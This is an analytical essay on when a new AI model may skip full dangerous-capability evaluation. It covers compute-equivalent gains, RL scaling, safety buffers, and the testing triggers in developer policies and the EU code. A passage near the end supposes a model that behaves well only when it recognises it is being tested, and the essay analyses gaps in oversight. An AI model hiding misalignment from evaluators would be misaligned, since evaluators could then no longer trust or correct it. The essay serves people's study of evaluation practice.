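For Model B, the developer has to consider reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks, fine-tuning on specialised data, longer reasoning during use, better tools and scaffolding, and groups of agents that work together. Only reinforcement learning and fine-tuning alter the model itself. The other changes can make an existing model more capable.

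### Expressing a new method as extra compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such changes on the same scale as training compute. They start with a model trained with compute C and measure how much a technique improves its performance. They then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to do equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is:

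gain = C′ / C

This is the same kind of number as the factor of 1.5 for Model B's better recipe, so a developer can multiply it into K.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took results from published papers, and most of their values are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its creators had fine-tuned to use tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. The survey covers five types of technique:

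| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, which uses a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programs | None | About 80 times |
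| Choosing a solution | A second model that rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Minerva, fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on general science; over 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. A developer comparing two models only by total training compute would therefore see almost no difference between one with such a technique and one without.

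The individual estimates are unreliable. If extra training compute hardly helps with a task, even a modest improvement from another source looks enormous. A straight-line fit gave Minerva a 1,200,000-fold gain on one mathematics benchmark when it also took a majority vote among its answers, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausibly high. The thousandfold gain from specialised data that Goemans and colleagues cite probably comes from one of them. People who invent a technique also tend to report the benchmarks on which it works best. For agents that browse the web or run code, the ratio may be meaningless, because a model without tools could not do the task however long it was trained.

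Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining techniques yields less than the product of their separate gains, but had too little data to check. *Thomson* (2026) describes a case that is consistent with this. Its developers further trained an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, and also tried a method called Fusion that costs four times as much to run. The original model averaged about 65.1 points. Fusion alone raised this to 71.2, and further training alone raised it to 71.9. Using both raised it to 73.9, a gain of 8.8 points, compared with 12.9 for the sum of the separate gains.

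The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have built several of the techniques it covers into ordinary training. Current reasoning models work step by step without being prompted to, so multiplying K by 9 for step-by-step prompting would count the same improvement twice if Model A already reasoned this way. The survey's unit is still useful, and Epoch AI has since applied it to reasoning models.

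### The first reasoning models and GPT-5

OpenAI's o1, introduced in 2024, was the first of these. Its likely predecessor was GPT-4o. OpenAI fine-tuned o1 on examples of reasoning and used reinforcement learning to make it reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, and used it to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was about nine times as much on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across several models and benchmarks, the central estimate was about 10 times, within a range of 1 to 100.

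The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their base models. A developer going by training compute alone would have set K at 1.2 or less. If Model A's true success rate is 4.9% and the slope is 2, the successor would be expected to solve about three of the 60 tasks at a K of 1.2, and 16 or 17 at a K of 10.

Some of this gain comes from longer answers. Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers by treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. It attributed about half of the gain to training and half to extended thinking. But this relationship between the models is a guess, and even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI calls all of these estimates highly uncertain.

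The gain also differs between tasks. Reasoning models did no better than their counterparts on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and their advantage was largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This is a reason to expect larger gains in hacking than in biology. A developer can automatically check whether an attack on a test system worked and reward success, whereas judging a laboratory plan may take an expert.

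A year later, a comparison of training compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). An evaluator using only compute would have put K below 1 and concluded that GPT-5 could do nothing dangerous that GPT-4.5 could not. The gap between their general capability scores implies a K of about 28. Inferring that a smaller model lacks a capability because a larger one does is usually safer than the reverse, but only if the developer trained both in the same way.

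Epoch AI thinks this happened because post-training had become a much better use of compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

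Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon take up a large part of total compute, and developers could only keep increasing it by raising the total. If that has happened, compute totals now better reflect how much post-training a model received, though they still don't show what the developer trained it to do.

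### A further factor of 5 for Model B

Suppose that Model B's developer also used a new kind of reasoning training, and finds that it is worth a factor of 5 for the capability in question. K then rises from 3 to 15:

| | K = 3 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical slope for whole tasks | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Critical slope for single steps | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Tasks solved if the whole-task slope is 2 | 7 | 21 |
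| Tasks solved if the single-step slope is 2 | 18 | 44 |

With K = 3, Model B stays below 30 tasks in both forecasts. With K = 15, the conclusion depends on which slope is 2, and even the more favourable forecast leaves a margin of only nine tasks.

The developer has to avoid counting the same gain twice. If it calculated K from the two models' pretraining losses, K doesn't include the factor of 5, so the calculation should include it separately. If it calculated K from general benchmark scores measured after post-training, K already includes much of the gain. The trend may also include some of it. If each earlier model had better post-training than the one before, the slope of a curve fitted to their final scores reflects those improvements as well as the added compute, so it is already steeper.

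### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

A developer could avoid relying on a single multiplier if performance rose predictably with the amount of reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that it can, at least for one model and one kind of task. They fitted this curve:

R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

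R is the share of attempts that succeed, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning alone. R_0 is the success rate before this training, and R_max is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 10% with a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1, it reaches 35% at C_mid, 43% with twice that compute and 55% with ten times as much.

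Khatri and colleagues ran their main test with a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of mathematics problems, and kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000, and the later results followed the forecast closely. A forecast for a larger mixture-of-experts model, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, also held. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other.

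This suggests a new way to argue that a model lacks a capability. If the fitted ceiling is below the capability threshold, more of the same training should never take the model past it. But the ceiling depends on details of the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% in one setup by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. If the threshold had been 55%, this small engineering fix would have invalidated the argument. Letting the model reason for longer during training also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first, so a developer comparing the two recipes early on could have misjudged which was more dangerous.

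*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) connects these curves to pretraining. Models with a lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and this relation became more regular as the amount increased. The researchers could fit the full curve only for models with 20 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

With such a relation, the developer of Model B could use two measures instead of one:

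log-odds = α + β × log10(effective compute) + γ × log10(reinforcement learning compute)

Suppose reinforcement learning made up 1% of Model A's training compute, and the developer increased it tenfold for Model B. That increase alone would add only 9% to Model A's total. But if β is 2 and γ is 1, the forecast for Model B rises from seven tasks to 16. A tenfold increase is realistic, since Khatri and colleagues report a larger one between OpenAI's o1 and o3. The developer would have to estimate γ from models that received different amounts of reinforcement learning, using tasks on which those models score above zero.

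The amount of training compute is probably not enough to predict what an agent can do, because the variety of its training also matters. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to use tools, browse the web, write software and carry out professional work. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models on artificial tool-use tasks and derived a law that predicts how well an agent handles new tasks. When more training data was available, adding new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and field that it covers. Adding environments helped most, followed by adding tasks,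 then by making more attempts at the same tasks. The fitted exponents varied between settings, so a developer can use this ranking but has to measure the rates of improvement itself.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings change predictably as compute grows, but it also cites a 2023 study in which average reward was too uneven to forecast easily.

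A forecast of how well a model will do the task it was trained on may also be a poor guide to how well it will do a dangerous one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A developer that trained Model B only on mathematics therefore can't assume that the model's hacking ability stayed the same, and can't infer how it changed from what happened to another company's model.

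Cheng and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or makes a model use rare ones more often. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, the original Qwen model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts but solved 34% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics, it succeeded in 9.9% of single attempts and solved 51% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Making many attempts with Model A could therefore reveal abilities that further training might make reliable, but it would not give an upper limit on what the model could solve after that training. On several other tasks, mostly in mathematics, training raised the success rate of single attempts but reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all.

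A more cautious method is to assume that Model B's post-training will be as good as any yet achieved with similar compute. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, larger base models often scored lower than smaller ones, but the best results after post-training rose consistently with pretraining compute. A forecast based on those best results would account for every method that developers had already used on the models in the data, but not for a method first used on Model B.

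### Gains without a new model

Goemans and colleagues call improvements that don't depend on a better base model "non-model gains". Their definition excludes standard post-training, so it leaves out most of the reinforcement learning described above. They divide the gains into three types:

- Inference gain comes from using more compute when the model runs.
- Systems gain comes from additions for a particular use, such as tools, scaffolding and narrow fine-tuning.
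- Asset gain comes from things the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data on undisclosed software flaws or specialised government hardware.

Inference gain is the easiest to measure. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual token budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly. Testers usually allow about 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The team allowed 5 million, and scores kept rising well beyond the usual limit. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark where the team tested them. On some, telling the model whether each answer was right helped a great deal. Attackers often get this feedback automatically, because they can see whether an attempt to break in worked. Running many attempts in parallel helped least on tasks where each action changes the environment, as in hacking. For those tasks, developers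 should give the model longer attempts as well as more of them.

Researchers disagree about how much strong models gain from the systems built around them. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that hand-designed search procedures, separate planners and teams of workers added little to strong agents in machine-learning engineering, and often made them worse. Its hypothesis is that developers now train models inside coding tools, where the models learn to plan and recover from mistakes without the scaffolding they used to need. Goemans and colleagues argue that complex systems can gain more than simple ones from a better base model. One of their examples is Big Sleep, in which Google gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. The two views may be compatible, since a strong model may no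 longer need help with planning but still can't use a debugger without access to one.

Poor results from teams of agents may not last either. A 2025 essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that most current teams rely on elaborate prompts and that developers will train agents to work together instead. If so, failures by a group of Model A copies would be weak evidence that a group of Model B copies trained to cooperate would also fail.

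Asset gain is the hardest type for developers to rule out, because they can't test a model with assets they don't have. However, few people have such assets. Goemans and colleagues expect further gains from putting models in robots, from models that keep learning while in use, and from interactions among large numbers of deployed systems.

One objection to Goemans and colleagues' argument is that the base model still limits what any addition can achieve. Big Sleep and most other striking examples used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that cheaper methods let more people reach dangerous capabilities even if the frontier doesn't move. The objection gives the developer of Model B some reason to doubt extreme gains, but the developer can't tell where the limit lies without trying the additions. Critics may also think it is too early to regulate companies, agents or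 cloud services as well as models. Goemans and colleagues concede that some of their proposals face serious legal and technical obstacles, but think preparation should start before model testing has clearly failed.

These gains mean that an inference that is correct at release can be false a year later, even if the model's parameters haven't changed. Someone may publish a better scaffold, or running the model may become cheap enough for much longer attempts. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can watch for this and restrict access, but it can't restrict access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers keep retesting released models as new techniques appear. They think forecasting is most promising for inference gain and much less so for systems and asset gain.

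Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, which triggers protective measures at a level of capability below the dangerous one. In the running example, suppose Model B is released with K = 3 and later methods might be worth up to a factor of 5. With a slope of 2, those methods would add 2 × log10(5), or about 1.4, to its log-odds. To stay below 50% afterwards, Model B must start below about 20%, so the developer should lower the limit from 30 tasks to 12. Model B passes, because its forecast is seven tasks. With a slope of 3, the limit falls to between six and seven tasks and the forecast rises to about 11, so Model B fails.

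New techniques developed after the release also use up the buffer. Once they have added a factor of 5, the developer has to test Model B again or stop claiming that it lacks the capability.

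## Rules that exempt a new model from full testing

A developer that relies on a safety buffer needs a rule for when to run the next full evaluation, and that rule also determines which models are exempt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first based these rules on ratios of effective compute. All three have since dropped the ratios, and the European code never had one.

### Numeric triggers

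Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained the most explicit rule. Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment of each new model, to find out whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment (Anthropic's name for a full evaluation). A new model counted as notably more capable if it met at least one of two criteria:

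- Its results on automated tests in risky fields had improved as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them.
- Six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

If a model met neither condition, "no further testing is necessary", although the staff member in charge of the policy could still order a comprehensive assessment. In the running example, K is 3, so Anthropic's rule would have exempted Model B if it came out within six months of Model A's assessment. If the developer had measured K as 3 when it was actually 5, it would have skipped tests that its own policy required.

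OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing its models often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

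How much risk each ratio allows depends on how steeply success rises with compute. Suppose that Model A's true success rate is 4.9%, its upper bound, and that its successor stays just below the trigger:

| Developer's trigger | Tasks an untested successor would solve if the slope is 2 | Slope at which it would solve 30 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 times | 5 | 9.9 |
| Anthropic, 4 times | 9 | 4.9 |
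| Google DeepMind, 6 times | 12 | 3.8 |

All three rules leave a wide margin if the slope is 2. But when the developer in the running example estimated the slope from easier tasks, the 95% interval extended to 4.6. A slope that high barely justifies skipping full testing for steps smaller than fourfold, and doesn't justify skipping it for all steps smaller than sixfold.

A time-based trigger has a different weakness, because the amount of progress in six months can change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's investigation of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, six months brings as much progress as about 11 months used to. METR was confident that faster growth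 in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a developer tracking only training compute would have missed it.

Anthropic also used effective compute for the opposite inference, that a new model was dangerous because a comparable one was. If a model needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, Anthropic promised not to train other models with at least as much effective compute. A mistake in this inference would usually have delayed Anthropic's work without exposing anyone to an untested model.

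### The buffer that Anthropic could not measure

A fourfold interval between tests is safe only if the last model tested was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, therefore called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model with six times the effective compute of the one just tested should still lack the dangerous capability. Because the buffer was wider than the interval, a successor with 3.9 times the effective compute would still have a factor of about 1.5 to spare.

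Testers need to know the slope to turn a sixfold buffer into a pass mark. With a slope of 2, a sixfold step adds about 1.6 to a model's log-odds, so the tested model could solve up to ten of the 60 tasks and still leave enough room for that increase. The limit falls to five tasks with a slope of 3, and to one with a slope of 5.

In October 2024, after a year under this policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that in one field it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It said that its techniques “aren’t capable of giving confident buffer predictions”, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

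The same review found that one round of tests finished three days late, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic had been testing every three months and concluded that this pace led its teams to prioritize frequency over quality, so it extended the interval to six months.

It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

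Anthropic was unusually open about this, and there was little point in promising a number that nobody could measure. But the fourfold trigger stayed in the policy for another 16 months without the buffer that had justified it. If a tested model was close to the threshold, even a twofold increase might have taken it across. A footnote partly addressed this by letting the officer in charge limit further training to less than a fourfold increase when a model was only just below a threshold.

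### What triggers an assessment now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A full evaluation could therefore stop a model's release, so the rule for skipping one was important. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and relies more on published analysis.

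Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has publicly deployed and some that only its staff use. Between reports, it must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those earlier models did.

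The policy gives no ratio for "significantly". It now mentions effective compute only in a footnote about a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic explains there that if effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year with double the rate of progress.

The new trigger is better at catching improvements from post-training, which compute figures can miss. It also requires Anthropic to know something about the new model's abilities before deciding it is not significantly more capable. But the new trigger is harder for an outsider to check, because reasonable people could look at the same results and disagree about what counts as "significantly" more capable. An outsider with access to Anthropic's data could have checked whether a model had passed the old fourfold threshold.

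OpenAI dropped its ratio earlier, and its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier. The framework also covers existing models if the old assessment no longer applies because OpenAI has changed how people can use them. It covers incremental updates and distilled models only if their capabilities have increased significantly and unexpectedly. OpenAI runs automated tests first, then investigates in more depth if the scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold.

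The clause on incremental updates resembles the predecessor argument because it exempts an update from full testing unless something surprising turns up. Whether it works depends on how well the automated tests detect surprises. They could easily miss an ability that appears only after weeks of expert elicitation.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents its practices for California's frontier AI law and serves as its public summary under the European code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

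OpenAI now also ties assessment to a model's stage of development. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model moves from isolated research environments to use by employees and then to external release. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review to advance. A small increase in compute does not exempt a model from these reviews, although reviewers could still give weight to a comparison with its predecessor.

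In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind likewise replaced the sixfold trigger with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly. Its alert thresholds serve as a buffer. Deciding how far below the dangerous level to set them raises the same problem as Anthropic's sixfold buffer, because DeepMind has to predict how far its models will advance between tests.

The AI Act still uses compute to presume which models pose systemic risk. The companies now treat compute as one piece of evidence about a model's likely abilities, and no longer use it alone to decide whether to test the model.

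### The European test for similar models

The European code of practice comes closest to turning an inference between models into a formal test. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer runs light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the developer defines and justifies. These trigger points can be based on training compute, time, stage of development, the compute used when the model runs, or who has access. The developer must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, but doesn't have to repeat earlier work on the same model that is still valid.

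Appendix 2 reduces this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer compares the two models separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify on biological weapons but not on hacking. The main benefit is that the developer doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for any risk on which the model qualifies.

A model can qualify as a safe reference by going through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also have sufficient visibility into the model's design, abilities and safeguards, which it can easily get for its own models but usually can't for a competitor's closed model. There must also be no good reason to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. For example, if Model A had scored zero on the 60 tasks but later solved 35 with a new scaffold, its developer could hardly keep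 using it as a reference for hacking.

Once the developer has a reference model, it has to consider whether the new model could cause harm in a materially different way. Suppose Model A could only answer questions, while its successor can operate laboratory equipment. The successor would create a new risk scenario even if it had no more knowledge of biology, so the developer could not treat it as similar to Model A for that risk.

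The new model must then score no higher than the reference on light benchmarks relevant to the risk. This condition excludes most ordinary successors, so in practice the European test mostly allows inferences from a stronger model to a weaker one. Model B has three times Model A's effective compute, which would normally raise benchmark scores by more than any reasonable allowance for noise. Model C, which has the same recipe as Model B and a quarter of its compute, would have a much better chance of passing with Model B as its reference.

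The developer of Model B therefore cannot use Appendix 2 to argue that a small gain is harmless because the predecessor was far below the threshold. This may seem too strict if Model A was very bad at the tasks. However, nobody has to estimate K or a slope, and those estimates are the weakest parts of the predecessor argument. A compute rule would have exempted GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, but the European test would not have, because GPT-5 scored higher on benchmarks.

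Equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability when both models score close to 0% or 100%. The code therefore also requires that the models have no known differences that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. These include differences in design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. New reinforcement learning on long hacking exercises would count as such a difference, even if the benchmark scores had not changed. This requirement is similar to premise 4 and just as hard to verify.

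The developer also has to leave a margin for uncertainty. Suppose Models B and C each score 60% on a benchmark with 500 independent questions. If we treat the two results as independent samples, Model C's true score could be up to about five percentage points higher than Model B's at the one-sided 95% confidence level. To be confident that Model C was no better, the developer would need it to score about five points lower than Model B. Comparing the models question by question would usually reduce this margin, since both would get many of the same questions wrong.

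Model B loses its status as a safe reference if someone shows that it is more dangerous than its assessment suggested. The developer then has six months to find another safe reference for Model C or do the work it skipped, and must keep monitoring Model C in the meantime. Six months is still a long time, given that OpenAI ruled out Critical for Sol and within a month could not rule it out for Astra.

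### Chains of small steps

A rule that looks safe for one release can fail over several. Suppose a rule compares each model with its immediate predecessor and exempts it from full evaluation if effective compute grew less than fourfold. If Model B and the two models after it each have three times the effective compute of the one before, all three would be exempt, even though the last would have 27 times the effective compute of Model B's predecessor.

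If Model A's true success rate is 4.9% and the slope is 2, the last model's log-odds are:

−2.97 + 2 × log10(27) ≈ −0.1

The model's predicted score is 28 of the 60 tasks, or about 47%. If the slope were 2.1, the predicted score would exceed the threshold of 30 tasks, although no model since Model A would have been tested on them.

Comparing each new model with the last one that had a full evaluation prevents a series of small increases from escaping full testing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used this comparison. Suppose Model A was fully evaluated and each later model has three times the effective compute of the one before. Model B would be exempt, but the next model would have nine times Model A's effective compute and would need a comprehensive assessment. The time trigger works the same way, because the six months keep running until a model gets a full evaluation.

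Version 3.4 is less clear on this point. Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, and an analysis in a system card counts. If Model B's system card relied mainly on Model A's results, Model B could still become part of the baseline for the next model. Several models in a row could be assessed this way without any of them being "significantly more capable" than the ones before it.

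Anthropic's Risk Reports have to assess all its deployed models at least every six months, which limits how long this can continue. But the policy lets the company analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. If Anthropic grouped Model B with Model A because the step between them was small, it would be repeating the inference instead of checking it. The policy would be safer if it required full testing of at least the most capable model in each group.

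OpenAI's framework restarts the comparison with every new frontier model it plans to release. Small gains could add up unnoticed only across incremental updates, and only if OpenAI judged each gain against the previous update. DeepMind's alert thresholds stay fixed when it releases a new model, so small gains can't add up unnoticed as long as it repeats the tests often enough.

The European test blocks chains of exemptions in two ways. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself, and the new model can't score higher than the reference. The second rule prevents a series of models from gradually approaching a threshold, unless the developer dismisses improvements as noise. If each of ten models scored one point higher than the last, and the developer ignored every increase, the tenth would score ten points above the original reference. Comparing all ten with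 the original would reveal the trend.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it made that model a fixed reference without using a ratio. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic explained that it had become harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it wanted. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published the report anyway. This seems sensible when an inability claim is doubtful, because the safety argument no longer depends on that claim alone.

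### How developers argue from earlier models

Anthropic applied its numeric exemption to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. In an addendum to the Claude Opus 4 system card, it concluded that the new model met neither criterion for being notably more capable, so its policy did not require a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, to track the model's progress and check its assumptions. It released Opus 4.1 with the same level of safeguards as Opus 4, which limited the harm a mistake could cause. The exemption covered only whether the new model needed even stronger safeguards.

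In more recent system cards, developers rely on comparing test results. For example, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI extended its finding for GPT-5.6 Sol to Terra and Luna. These comparisons are more like the European test than the old compute triggers, because the developers tested each new model and looked for signs that it was better than the reference model.

Developers also argue from earlier models about how a new model will behave. This continuity argument concerns what a model tends to do, whereas the predecessor argument concerns what it can do. In its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, Anthropic claims that its current models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that it has not noticed. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely.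 The others draw on experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the current models' training, and direct assessments of those models.

A record of good behaviour is limited evidence by itself. If ten earlier models had all been free of severe misalignment, and every model had the same chance of having it, that chance could still be as high as 26% by the calculation used for Model A. The record could also be wrong, because a model that recognised when it was being tested might have behaved well only then.

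Behaviour also has no equivalent of the scaling trend. More effective compute usually makes a model more capable, so a developer knows in which direction to expect a change, but a larger model might behave better or worse than its predecessor. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would undermine the claim based on earlier models, and perhaps also the one based on experiments if Anthropic ran them on weaker models. The four claims would then provide less support than four independent claims, because the same change could undermine two of them.

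Direct assessment of the current models therefore matters for the same reason as light tests of Model B. Both can reveal a change that the earlier models gave no reason to expect. But good elicitation can at least make it harder for a model to hide an ability, whereas testers can't easily reproduce every situation in which a model might behave badly.

### When a forecast counts against a developer

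*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Anthropic relied on extrapolation, basing its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

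In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration was also close enough to twofold that waiting for a clear measurement could have meant acting too late.

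Anthropic will have declared the threshold met earlier than necessary if its forecast is too high. But if the rules accept a developer's forecast for Model B in place of a full evaluation, and that forecast is too low, the developer may release a dangerous model and discover the mistake only from how people use it.
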